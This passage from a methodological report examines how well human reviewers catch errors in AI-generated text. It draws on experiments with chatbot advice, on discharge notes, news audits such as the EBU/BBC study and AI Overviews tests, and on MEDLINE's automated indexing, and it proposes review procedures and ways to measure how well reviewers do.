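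The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants 30 seconds a question. The time limit did not make them significantly more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. They followed it on 72.3 percent of the questions where they had consulted it, compared with 74.6 percent for people with no limit. The limit did reduce the share of correct answers on questions without the chatbot, from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they found that people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. They counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of this result. An editor in a hurry may likewise suspect that a figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong one.

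These experiments are further from editing than the other two, because the participants wanted an answer to a puzzle, had no source document and weren't responsible for a publication. But their situation was similar to that of an editor who asks a chatbot whether a doubtful sentence is true. If the editor follows the chatbot's suggestion without opening the source, a second machine has assessed the item but no person has checked it.

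### When the reviewer knows the case

Reviewers sometimes do much better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes, which record a patient's treatment and what should happen next. Each first wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edited a language model's drafts for the same cases.

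An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that physicians catch five fabrications in six. All six were reacting to the same error, and an unperformed procedure is fairly conspicuous to someone who has just written up the case.

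The audit also found six drafts that left something out. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those cases, 21 left out the same thing. Song and colleagues infer from this that the missing details were minor. They may be right, but it also means that many reviewers would probably not have noticed the omissions, because they would have left out the same details themselves.

Editing also didn't always improve the drafts. Three other physicians rated the notes without knowing how each had been written. They gave the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited ones 4.38 and the handwritten ones 4.20. The order was the same for completeness. The edited notes were more concise, and raters found them about as useful as the drafts. The small differences in correctness and completeness between drafts and edited notes disappeared when the researchers counted only the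 first time each rater saw a case, so editing probably did little harm, but it didn't make the notes measurably more accurate either.

Reviewers of discharge notes have much the same advantages as reporters checking short summaries of their own stories: the source is limited, the text is short, and they know the material. In a study of dictated medical notes, too, review removed most of the errors.

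### When correcting takes longer than writing

The physicians in Seoul took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note and 32 seconds to edit a draft. They had written up the same cases earlier that day, which may explain some of the time saved. Editing can save no time when a draft differs a lot from what the reviewer would have written.

Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a large rural health system, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with clinicians' replies. They conclude that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than it would take to write a reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). Differences between a draft and a clinician's reply are only a rough guide to editing time, though, because a doctor can delete three needless paragraphs in a second but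 may have to look through the patient's record to correct a single wrong dose.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out that a bad draft either needs heavy editing, which defeats the purpose of drafting, or goes to the patient with its errors. A count of edits can therefore mislead, because it falls when reviewers get careless, as a count of caught errors does. Comparing drafts with what experts wrote independently avoids this problem. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that a method called TADPOLE reduced editing by 26 percent in the Dartmouth research.

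Reviewers also spend time on drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, whose overall use of AI drafts was 19.4 percent. Better prompts had raised use from 12 to 20 percent. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered.

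If reviewers look at every draft before deciding whether to use it, drafting saves time only when:

time to read and judge a draft < share of drafts used × (time to write − time to correct a usable draft)

Suppose writing an item takes three minutes, correcting a usable draft takes one, and reviewers use one draft in five. The drafts save an average of 24 seconds an item, but if reading each one and deciding whether to use it takes 30 seconds, the service loses six seconds an item. If reviewers use half the drafts, it gains 30 seconds. A service can measure all four quantities in a week. It should include the time spent checking facts, because otherwise the tool will appear to save the most time when reviewers check the least.

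A reviewer should also be free to discard a draft and start again. If most sentences need changing, the reviewer has to keep both the source and the draft in mind, and a wrong detail from the draft can easily survive. A useful rule is to start again when the draft gets the main point wrong.

### A review procedure

Suppose a local news site asks a language model to summarise the minutes of a council meeting. According to the minutes, councillors voted 7 to 4 to ask residents about closing the Mill Street library. Closing it would save $180,000 over three years. Councillor Ruth Dale did not vote because her husband owns the building next door. The model writes:

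*Councillors voted 7–4 to close the Mill Street library, which will save the town $180,000 a year. "We had no choice," said Councillor Ruth Dale.*

The draft reads well and every name in it is right. An editor who reads only the draft would have little reason to stop. The following steps would find all of its errors:

1. **Read the source first.** Before opening the draft, write down the main point and anything surprising. Here the notes might read "vote to consult, not close" and "Dale didn't vote, husband owns next door". If the source is very long, read at least its summary and the sections that record decisions.
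2. **List the names, numbers, dates and quotations in the draft.** Include the verbs that state what somebody decided or did, because a change from "consult on closing" to "close" alters no name or number. Software can highlight most of these details, but the reviewer should still look for any it has missed.
3. **Match each detail to the source.** Check what the detail refers to as well as the detail itself. The figure $180,000 is in the minutes, but it covers three years. Search for the exact words of each quotation. If a detail isn't in the source, find another source for it or delete it, however likely it sounds.
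4. **Ask what is missing.** Go back to the notes from the first step and see whether the draft covers them. For common types of story, use a short list of things that people tend to forget, such as a one-off sale in a company's results or the defendant's plea in a court report.
5. **Record the result.** Note each error, its kind, whether it was corrected and how long the check took. Record clean items as well, or nobody will know how many items the errors came from.

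In the second and third steps, the editor works from the draft to the source to find things that shouldn't be in the draft. In the fourth, the editor works from the source to the draft to find what was left out, and would notice that the story quotes Dale without mentioning her husband's building. An important claim also needs a second, independent source in case the first is wrong.

Matching 12 details at 15 seconds each takes three minutes. Reading a short source, looking for omissions and recording the result might take another two. The total is three minutes longer than the two-minute check in the worked example, which adds $1.50 per item at $30 an hour. If 4 percent of items were faulty and the procedure raised the share of errors fixed from 60 to 90 percent, it would prevent 12 more errors per 1,000 items. The extra time would be worthwhile for items in which an error does more than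 $125 of harm. Flagged items are faulty more often, so their threshold would be about $47, even though reviewers already fix 75 percent of those errors. The 90 percent is an assumption, so a service should measure what its own reviewers achieve.

When an alert can't wait five minutes, the editor should check the main verb and the main figure against the source and leave out everything else until someone has checked it. A one-line alert with two checked facts is safer than three paragraphs that an editor has skimmed.

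### Pay, feedback and planted errors

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave tested whether payment and feedback would help people catch a chatbot's errors. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, against 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 percent against 87.6 percent), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

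That is a large improvement, but they still followed the wrong answer more often than not. The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so it's unclear which helped. Feedback seems more useful for a newsroom, because paying editors for each error they report could encourage them to report trivial ones, and paying them by the item would reward speed.

Reviewers seldom get immediate feedback at work because usually nobody knows which items are wrong. A manager can provide it by planting an error in a sound item and sending it to a reviewer along with the real work. If the reviewer approves the item, the software blocks its publication and shows them what they missed. As in tests of a machine check, the planted errors should include omissions and come from past audits where possible.

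Planting errors also means that reviewers encounter errors more often. If a reviewer checks 50 items a day and 1 percent contain errors, planting one error a day makes errors about three times as frequent. The results can also be used to estimate how many errors reviewers catch. If they find 45 of 60 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 63 and 84 percent. Staff should know that the tests take place, and managers should use the results to improve the check before they use them to judge anyone. Otherwise reviewers may spend their effort trying to guess which items are tests.

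### Reading the source before the draft

Evidence from medicine supports showing reviewers the source first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians and laypeople were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view than if they saw it afterwards. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. This is a reason to be wary of tools that show a persuasive argument for each claim before the evidence.

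A doctor can make a diagnosis in advance because it is a single judgement, but an editor can't guess a whole summary before reading it. The notes in the first step of the procedure are a compromise. They commit the editor to a main point, so a draft with a different one will stand out, but they don't cover most of the smaller details, which the editor still has to match one by one.

### Warnings and the opposite mistake

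Warning reviewers that the machine makes mistakes takes almost no time or money. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* concludes that a warning reduces how much people pick up an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, participants classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Afterwards, 93 percent of the warned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. But among people who had noticed errors, the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. A warning may therefore help people accept that errors exist without indicating how many to expect, and it can't show an editor which sentence is wrong.

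Too much suspicion is also a problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though the two overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, giving a case to either the radiologist or the AI is usually better than having the AI assist the radiologist.

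This result is evidence against the view that reviewers simply trust machines too much. But a radiologist weighing a probability has no document to check it against, while an editor checking a summary usually does. If the minutes give a period as "over three years", the editor can check the summary against that wording, however much they trust the model. Matching details to the source keeps editors from trusting the model too much or too little, at least for facts that the source contains.

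Giving the radiologists more contextual information improved their performance. This fits the general advice to give reviewers more evidence, although patient information is a different kind of evidence from a news source.

### Links and limits

Linking each claim to its source helps editors find that evidence faster. If clicking on "$180,000" opens the right line of the minutes, matching might take five seconds instead of 15, which would cut the time for 12 details from three minutes to one. But a model can link a claim to a real passage that doesn't support it, and an editor who sees a link beside every sentence may take the links as proof and not open any of them. The screen should therefore show the cited words beside the claim. Some of the planted errors should have links to the wrong passage, to test whether editors read what they open. Links don't help editors catch omissions, since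 a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to.

Limiting how many items each editor reviews protects the time needed for matching. If each item takes five minutes and an editor can review for six hours a day, the limit is 72 items. A manager who assigns 180 allows only two minutes for each, even if the written procedure requires more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people reasoned worse with a 30-second limit on each item, but this doesn't show how long an editor can keep checking before attention drops. A service can find out by comparing how many planted errors its editors catch in the first and last hours of a shift, then shorten the shift or rotate the work if they catch fewer in the last hour.

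The same method can test any of these remedies. The service randomly assigns items to the usual check or the new one, plants the same kinds of error in both groups and compares the share that reviewers fix. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that share from 60 to 80 percent, it needs about 80 planted errors in each group. With ten reviewers, that is 16 errors per person, or fewer than one a day for a month. The service should also count how many correct items reviewers damage under each check, because a reviewer who rewrites freely can introduce errors while removing others.

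## Comparing error rates in news and AI answers

A newsroom that tests its own review procedure can decide who writes each item and who checks it. Most published error rates for news come from outsiders who collected finished articles or chatbot answers and had no such control. Their figures may or may not be evidence about human oversight, depending on what they compared.

### What a fair comparison needs

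Suppose a news site wants to know whether a language model should summarise council meetings. A fair test would compare three summaries of the same minutes: a reporter's, the model's, and the model's after an editor has corrected it.

| Versions compared | What the newsroom learns |
|---|---|
| Model alone, and model with review | How many errors the review removes |
| Reporter, and model with review | Whether readers would get more or fewer errors after a switch |
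| Reporter, and model alone | Whether the model could manage without a reviewer |

The reporter's version should go through the usual editing, because that is what readers would otherwise get. The editor who reviews the model's drafts should have only as much time as on a normal day. All three versions have to cover the same meetings. If the model covers routine meetings while reporters cover disputes, the model may make fewer errors only because routine meetings are easier to cover.

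Raters counting errors shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each text, because those who expect a machine to make mistakes may look harder for them. Removing the byline may not be enough if the model has a recognisable style, so someone could first put every text into the same house style without changing the facts.

Raters also need one definition of error, including a rule for refusals. If an assistant declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong, 10 percent of its answers are wrong. An assistant that answers all 100 and gets 14 wrong has a higher error rate but gives 86 right answers instead of 72.

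The severity of errors matters because reviewers may remove the trivial ones and leave the serious ones. If a batch of summaries contains ten misspelled names and one false accusation, an editor who corrects only the names has a detection rate of 91 percent.

The test doesn't need an enormous sample. If 4 percent of drafts are faulty and review lowers that to 1.6 percent, researchers who check separate sets of unreviewed and reviewed drafts need about 740 in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they check the same drafts before and after review, they need about 330, assuming that reviewers add no errors. When comparing the model with reporters, using the same meetings for both reduces the required sample much less, because reporters and the model make different mistakes.

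### The American newspaper audit

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent AI-generated and another 3.9 percent mixed, meaning that only some passages looked AI-written. The combined share was 1.7 percent at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

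The researchers then checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones, a ratio of 8.2 to 1. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Because only five human-written articles were faulty, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20, but chance alone can't explain a gap this large.

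Newspapers had already published these articles, so the 41 percent is the error rate that remained after any checking. If all 100 articles had contained errors at first, reviewers could have corrected at most 59 percent of them. If half had, reviewers would have corrected only 18 percent. Some of the mistakes look easy to catch. An article about the history of a local paper said the paper is printed five days a week instead of two, which anyone on the staff could have corrected.

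The audit still can't show what oversight achieves, because nobody outside the newspapers knows how much review each article received. Editors may have read some articles line by line and published others unread. Russell and colleagues write that human revision did not correct the errors. That is true of the errors they found, but they could not count those that editors had already removed.

Leaving out the mixed articles adds to the problem. When an editor rewrites half of a draft, Pangram may well label the result mixed, so the 100 AI-generated articles are probably among those that people changed least. But an editor who corrects only one wrong figure won't change the label.

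The two groups also differed in subject and newspaper size. Pangram flagged 16.1 percent of articles on science and technology but only 5.2 percent of those on crime and justice. It also flagged articles in small papers more often than those in large ones, and a small paper with few editors may make more mistakes whether or not it uses AI. Matching each AI-generated article with a human-written one on the same subject from the same newspaper would have largely controlled for these differences, but Russell and colleagues describe no matching. They also don't say that the checkers were unaware of the labels, and they didn't grade the errors by severity.

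Some errors are also easier for an outsider to find than others. A checker can look up the date a federal programme expires, but can't easily find out what a shopkeeper told a reporter. If human-written articles contain more first-hand reporting, more of their errors may have escaped notice.

The labels come from a commercial detector sold by Pangram Labs, and some of the paper's authors are from that company. The company gains if AI writing seems common and its detector seems reliable. The paper offers some evidence for the labels. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when few people had access to ChatGPT. GPTZero, a competing detector, agreed with Pangram on 98 percent of 500 articles that Pangram considered human and on 78 percent of 500 that it considered AI-generated.

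Suppose GPTZero was right that people wrote the remaining 22 percent, and that the usual 5 percent of those articles were faulty. The error rate among articles actually written by AI would then be about 51 percent, not 41. Random mislabelling would therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. A consistent bias could make it look larger, for example if Pangram tends to flag vague, formulaic prose and careless reporters write more of it.

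### What newspapers disclosed

In a separate check on disclosure, Russell and colleagues read 200 articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper. Only seven told readers that AI had been used. On their websites, 186 of the newspapers had no AI policy, 12 allowed AI use and two banned it.

Disclosure is often limited to certain products. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81 percent of its weather coverage. The researchers also traced the work of ten reporters who had at least three flagged articles each. The flagged share of their output rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 40 percent in 2025, and none of them disclosed using AI. These reporters aren't typical, because the researchers selected them for their use of AI.

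At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7 percent of news articles. Most of the writers it flagged on the opinion pages were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. A newsroom's rules for its own reporters don't cover text from outside contributors, so Russell and colleagues suggest that papers ask them to declare their use of AI when they submit an article.

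A label that says "written with AI" would help readers more than researchers, who would also need to know who checked the article, and against what, to measure oversight. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep a log of how they used AI. If the log also recorded how each article was reviewed, auditors could later compare articles that an editor checked against the source with those an editor only skimmed.

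### The EBU and BBC study

No journalist checks a chatbot's answer to a news question before the user sees it, so a study of chatbots measures their output without human review. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such studies with the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and didn't choose them to trip up the assistants.

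271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45 percent had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31 percent, accuracy in 20 percent and missing context in 14 percent. When minor issues are included, 81 percent of the answers had at least one issue.

The study meets some of the conditions for a fair test. The journalists recorded severity, and for accuracy they called an issue significant only if it could materially mislead the reader. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, but they knew that all the answers were machine-written. They also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants and want regulators to act. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which should have removed unfounded complaints. The method includes no similar check of answers the journalists had passed, so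 errors they missed probably went uncounted.

The study included no answers written by people. Journalists might also find significant issues in their colleagues' work if they applied the same criteria, especially one as subjective as sufficient context. The 20 percent figure shows that the assistants often misled people, but not that they did so more often than a reporter would have. To find that out, the broadcasters could have asked journalists to answer the same 30 questions under a deadline, mixed their unsigned answers with the assistants', and had outsiders rate them all.

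The 45 percent also combines very different faults. This table shows how often each assistant had a significant issue of each kind, calculated from the EBU's counts except for the first column, which the EBU gives directly:

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations* | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
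| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

*As a share of the answers that contained a quotation.

Gemini had by far the highest overall rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so its ranking depends on the measure. Sourcing problems account for most of its overall rate, since the EBU counts an answer without any direct source as a significant issue. The other three assistants had a combined rate of significant sourcing problems of 18 percent.

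The wording of the questions may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own material where possible, which most users don't do. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and cited Wikipedia's page about Yle. The outdated name is plainly an error, but ChatGPT might not have cited that page if the question hadn't mentioned Yle.

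The rate of significant issues varied widely with the subject of the question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A study with more questions like the second would have reported a much lower rate for the same assistants. Because each question has about 90 answers, the sample is less varied than its size suggests, and asking the same questions in more languages doesn't show how assistants would handle other questions.

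The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024, with 362 answers. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in that round to 37 percent of the BBC's 237 answers in 2025, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance. The rounds also differed in that the BBC used paid versions of some assistants the first time, and the later questions were less likely to concern developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

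### Measurements from 2026

The EBU tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash, and both models are now out of date. ChatGPT's free users already had a version of GPT-5 when the report appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU still cited the 45 percent figure at a United Nations side event in July 2026. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

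The Polish research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented its own repeat of the study in January 2026. In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, Markowska (2026), who works for the organisation, describes the results as close to those from other countries.

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above some search results, for The New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, 85 percent of the answers were right in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February, after it moved to Gemini 3.

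Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the right answers, and found that the share without full support rose from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 percent. In February, readers were more likely to get a right answer but less likely to be able to confirm it from the linked pages. This difference explains why Webb (2026), writing for Oumi in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gave the same test such a different headline from The Decoder's.

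Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. Oumi judged the answers with its own AI, which can also make mistakes. The test didn't include ordinary search results for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better without the summaries.

The widely quoted claim that Google's search summaries give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour is too high. It seems to come from applying the test's 9 percent error rate to all Google searches, which number more than 5 trillion a year, or about 570 million an hour. That gives roughly 50 million wrong answers an hour, but many searches produce no summary. If 13.7 percent of searches produced one, as in the study described next, the figure would be about 7 million an hour. Even that assumes that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

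The 13.7 percent comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. They split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages Google cited. About 11 percent of the claims lacked support or contradicted the source. At a minute per claim, one person would need more than 1,600 hours to check them all, so software presumably made most of the comparisons.

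Washington University's 11 percent is a share of claims, while the EBU's 31 percent for sourcing is a share of whole answers, so the lower figure does not show that Google does better. An average summary contained about 13 claims. If each had an independent 11 percent chance of lacking support, 78 percent of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. The real share is probably lower, because unsupported claims tend to occur together, but it must be well above 11 percent for summaries of this length unless nearly all the unsupported claims are in a few of them.

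The searches also differed. Google showed a summary for 46.1 percent of searches about hobbies and leisure but for only 7.5 percent of political ones, according to WashU (2026). An average over all these summaries is therefore a poor measure for political news. The EBU also considered testing AI Overviews but dropped the idea because Google often didn't show them for current news questions.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

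*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that included a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Questions with a false premise test only one skill, so a chatbot that spots propaganda may still get a death toll wrong, and 30 such questions are too few to rank ten services. But because chatbots and search engines were given the same questions, the test is a fairer comparison than a chatbot's error rate by itself.

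### What readers and viewers noticed

Some controlled studies compare human and automated news, but they measure audiences' opinions. Researchers at LMU Munich had more than 3,000 UK readers each rate one of 24 articles. Journalists wrote 12 by hand and edited the other 12, which were produced with the help of automation. Readers still found the automated articles significantly less comprehensible, according to LMU's *AI-generated news is harder to understand* (2024). They disliked the automated articles' word choice and handling of numbers, but were equally satisfied with the structure and flow of both kinds of article.

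The study compares human-written articles with edited automated ones and leaves out the unedited drafts. Editing may have greatly improved the automated articles without making them as clear as the human-written ones, or it may have done nothing. The researchers advise editors to cut some of the numbers and explain difficult words. That seems sensible for accuracy too, since readers may misunderstand a figure even when it is correct.

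Turvill's *Study: AI news videos benefit from a human touch* describes a study that compared three videos about each of 14 news events: one made by people, one highly automated, and one automated and then edited by journalists. The study involved 4,200 people in the UK, and 100 of them rated each of the 42 videos. They liked the highly automated videos significantly less than the human-made ones. Lacroix of City, University of London, reports that the study found no significant difference in how much people liked the human-made videos and the journalist-edited ones overall.

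Editing seems to have helped here, at least with how much people enjoyed the videos. The human-made videos came from PA Media and the automated ones used software from Wibbitz, so house style could explain some of the difference. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that the edited videos were as good as the human-made ones.

Neither study measured accuracy. An automated video about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo included a picture of another player, Fernando Torres, yet viewers didn't rate the human-made videos as more accurate on average. Most viewers have no way to check a news video, and they would have even less chance of noticing an invented quotation or a missing fact. A publisher can use such surveys to learn whether its audience will accept edited automation, but it has to check the items against their sources to learn how many are wrong.

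### The missing newsroom trial

None of these studies compared the accuracy of the same news items with and without an editor's review. The newspaper audit examined only published articles, while the chatbot studies and The Washington Post's tests of its podcast scripts examined only unedited AI output. The closest comparison is the Seoul study of discharge notes, in which raters judged all three versions without knowing which was which.

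A newsroom could run most of such a trial with work it already does. At 15 to 20 machine-written summaries a day, Bergens Tidende could save 330 drafts and their corrected versions in about a month. Someone outside the newsroom would then mix the two sets, remove anything that shows which is which, and compare each summary with the full story. At five minutes each, the 660 summaries would take 55 hours. Reporters could also summarize the same stories by hand, which would take about 22 hours at four minutes each, and checking those summaries would take about 27 more. Reporters should write their summaries before seeing the model's. For half the stories, the summary should be written by someone other than the story's reporter, because knowing the story well may matter more than whether a person or the model wrote the first draft.

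## Comparing error rates in indexing, medical records and forecasts

Library indexers, hospitals and weather services have come closer than newsrooms to measuring what human review adds. They often keep each version of a record or forecast, so researchers can later check it against the article, the recording or the weather. But some of their best-known figures compare different kinds of items, and people often quote them in the wrong units.

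### MEDLINE from suggestions to automation

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs MEDLINE, an index of more than 32 million medical research articles. Each record carries headings from a fixed list, so a search for "Myocardial Infarction" also finds articles that use only the term "heart attack". In 2002 NLM gave its indexers a program, the Medical Text Indexer, that suggested headings. The indexers could read the full article and decided which suggestions to keep. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) reports that their use of the suggestions rose from about 16 percent in 2002 to 62 percent in 2014. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that less experienced indexers seemed to rely on the suggestions heavily by 2007, while some experienced ones ignored them.

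In 2011 NLM had the program index articles from 14 journals before people reviewed the results. It began full automation with eight journals in 2019, and by April 2022 it had automated indexing for all the journals it indexed, with people curating selected records. The version it used, MTIA, relied on a dictionary of terms and rules that people had refined over many years. In April 2024 NLM replaced it with MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of earlier records to match headings to titles and abstracts. Neither program uses the full article, because of licensing restrictions.

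Sticco (2024) reports in *MEDLINE Indexing Update* that automation cut the wait for headings from between one and three months to one day, and that NLM also used it to index a backlog of about 850,000 records. A fair comparison has to count that gain, because a search by heading can't find an article that has no headings yet. Even if human indexers are careful, when they are two months behind, such searches miss every new article for two months.

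### Human studies that a filter hides

Researchers who review the evidence on a treatment try to find every relevant study in people. To avoid reading thousands of reports about mice, many use a filter that removes records that have an animal heading but not the heading "Humans". If the indexer leaves "Humans" off a clinical trial that also has an animal heading, the filter removes the trial.

Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, collected the records that this filter removed from a search for randomised trials published in 2021 and 2022. Two people independently screened each record and picked out the human studies. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026), in *Still a filtering failure?*, did the same for records from May to December 2024, when MTIX was in use. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

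| Who chose the headings | Records the filter removed | Human studies among them | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human indexers | 2,517 | 56 | 2.2% | 1.7–2.9% |
| Software, then a human curator | 3,062 | 69 | 2.3% | 1.8–2.8% |
| MTIA alone | 4,865 | 205 | 4.2% | 3.7–4.8% |
| MTIX alone | 2,285 | 25 | 1.1% | 0.7–1.6% |

MTIA's error rate was about twice that of the human indexers, and MTIX's was about half. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. NLM chose which records to curate, and those records may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the second and third rows are not enough to conclude that curators removed nearly half of MTIA's errors.

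The types of error also changed. Of the 205 human studies that MTIA hid, 32 had abstracts that mentioned earlier work on animals, and 39 involved an animal product such as milk or meat. None of the human indexers' 56 cases involved the first mistake. MTIX's errors most commonly came from articles that reported several studies, some on animals and at least one on people, which human indexers often missed too.

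If 1.1 percent of the removed records are human studies, someone who rereads them will find one for every 91 records. At a minute per record, finding each study takes about an hour and a half. With MTIA, finding one took 24 records. Rereading may still be worthwhile for a review that will guide treatment, but finding each missed study takes longer as the software improves.

### What these shares leave out

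The shares count only the mistakes that hide human studies. An indexer who put "Humans" on every record would score zero, even though the filter would then remove nothing. NLM's own tests suggest that MTIX doesn't do this, but the 1.1 percent figure doesn't rule it out.

The shares also depend on how many animal studies the search finds. Suppose an indexer leaves "Humans" off 25 human studies in each of two years, and twice as many reports about mice appear in the second year. The share of removed records that are human studies falls by almost half, though the indexer has not improved. Researchers would also have to count the human studies the filter keeps to learn what proportion of human studies it wrongly removes.

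The sets also covered different periods and probably different journals. In 2021 NLM had automated only 40 percent of journals, so human indexers handled the rest. The human indexers' set contained no non-English articles, while MTIA's had 522. A stronger test would have human indexers and MTIX choose headings for the same new articles.

The first row also may not show people working alone. NLM's indexers had had access to suggested headings since 2002, so the 2.2 percent is probably the error rate of experts using an older suggestion tool. It is still the right baseline for deciding whether to automate, because it is the error rate users had before automation.

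"Humans" is also an easy heading. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) compares the programs MTIX and MTIA with human indexers on about 40,000 records. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's headings that the indexers had also chosen) with recall (the share of the indexers' headings that the program found). MTIX scored 74 percent overall, against 58 percent for MTIA. Askin and colleagues report that MTIX scored 96 percent for "Humans" alone.

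The F1 score measures agreement with people, so their choices count as correct. Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, point out that a perfect indexer would score less than 100 percent, since it would disagree with people wherever they were wrong. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers suggested that human indexers missed about 3 percent of randomised trials and wrongly gave that label to about 5 percent of articles. In the filter studies, Askin and colleagues read the articles and judged for themselves instead of treating the earlier indexing as correct, which allowed them to find that MTIX did better than the people it had learned from.

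MTIX may still have learned the indexers' recurring mistakes, and it does less well on headings that people had used inconsistently. Some headings are unreliable whether people or software assign them. Smalheiser and colleagues list studies in which 27 percent of articles with the heading "Overdiagnosis" were about something else, and 47 percent of those labelled "Adaptive Clinical Trial" did not use that design. A result for "Humans" therefore can't be assumed to hold for other headings.

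### Twice as often or seven times?

In their follow-up, Askin and colleagues say they found that the filter excluded human studies at "nearly seven times the rate" under MTIA. That ratio comes from the 2025 paper, but it covers only randomised trials in clinical settings. The filter excluded 67 of those trials among MTIA's 4,865 records (1.38 percent) and five among the human indexers' 2,517 (0.20 percent), a 6.9-fold difference. The same paper's rates of 4.2 and 2.2 percent, which differ by less than a factor of two, are not limited to those trials.

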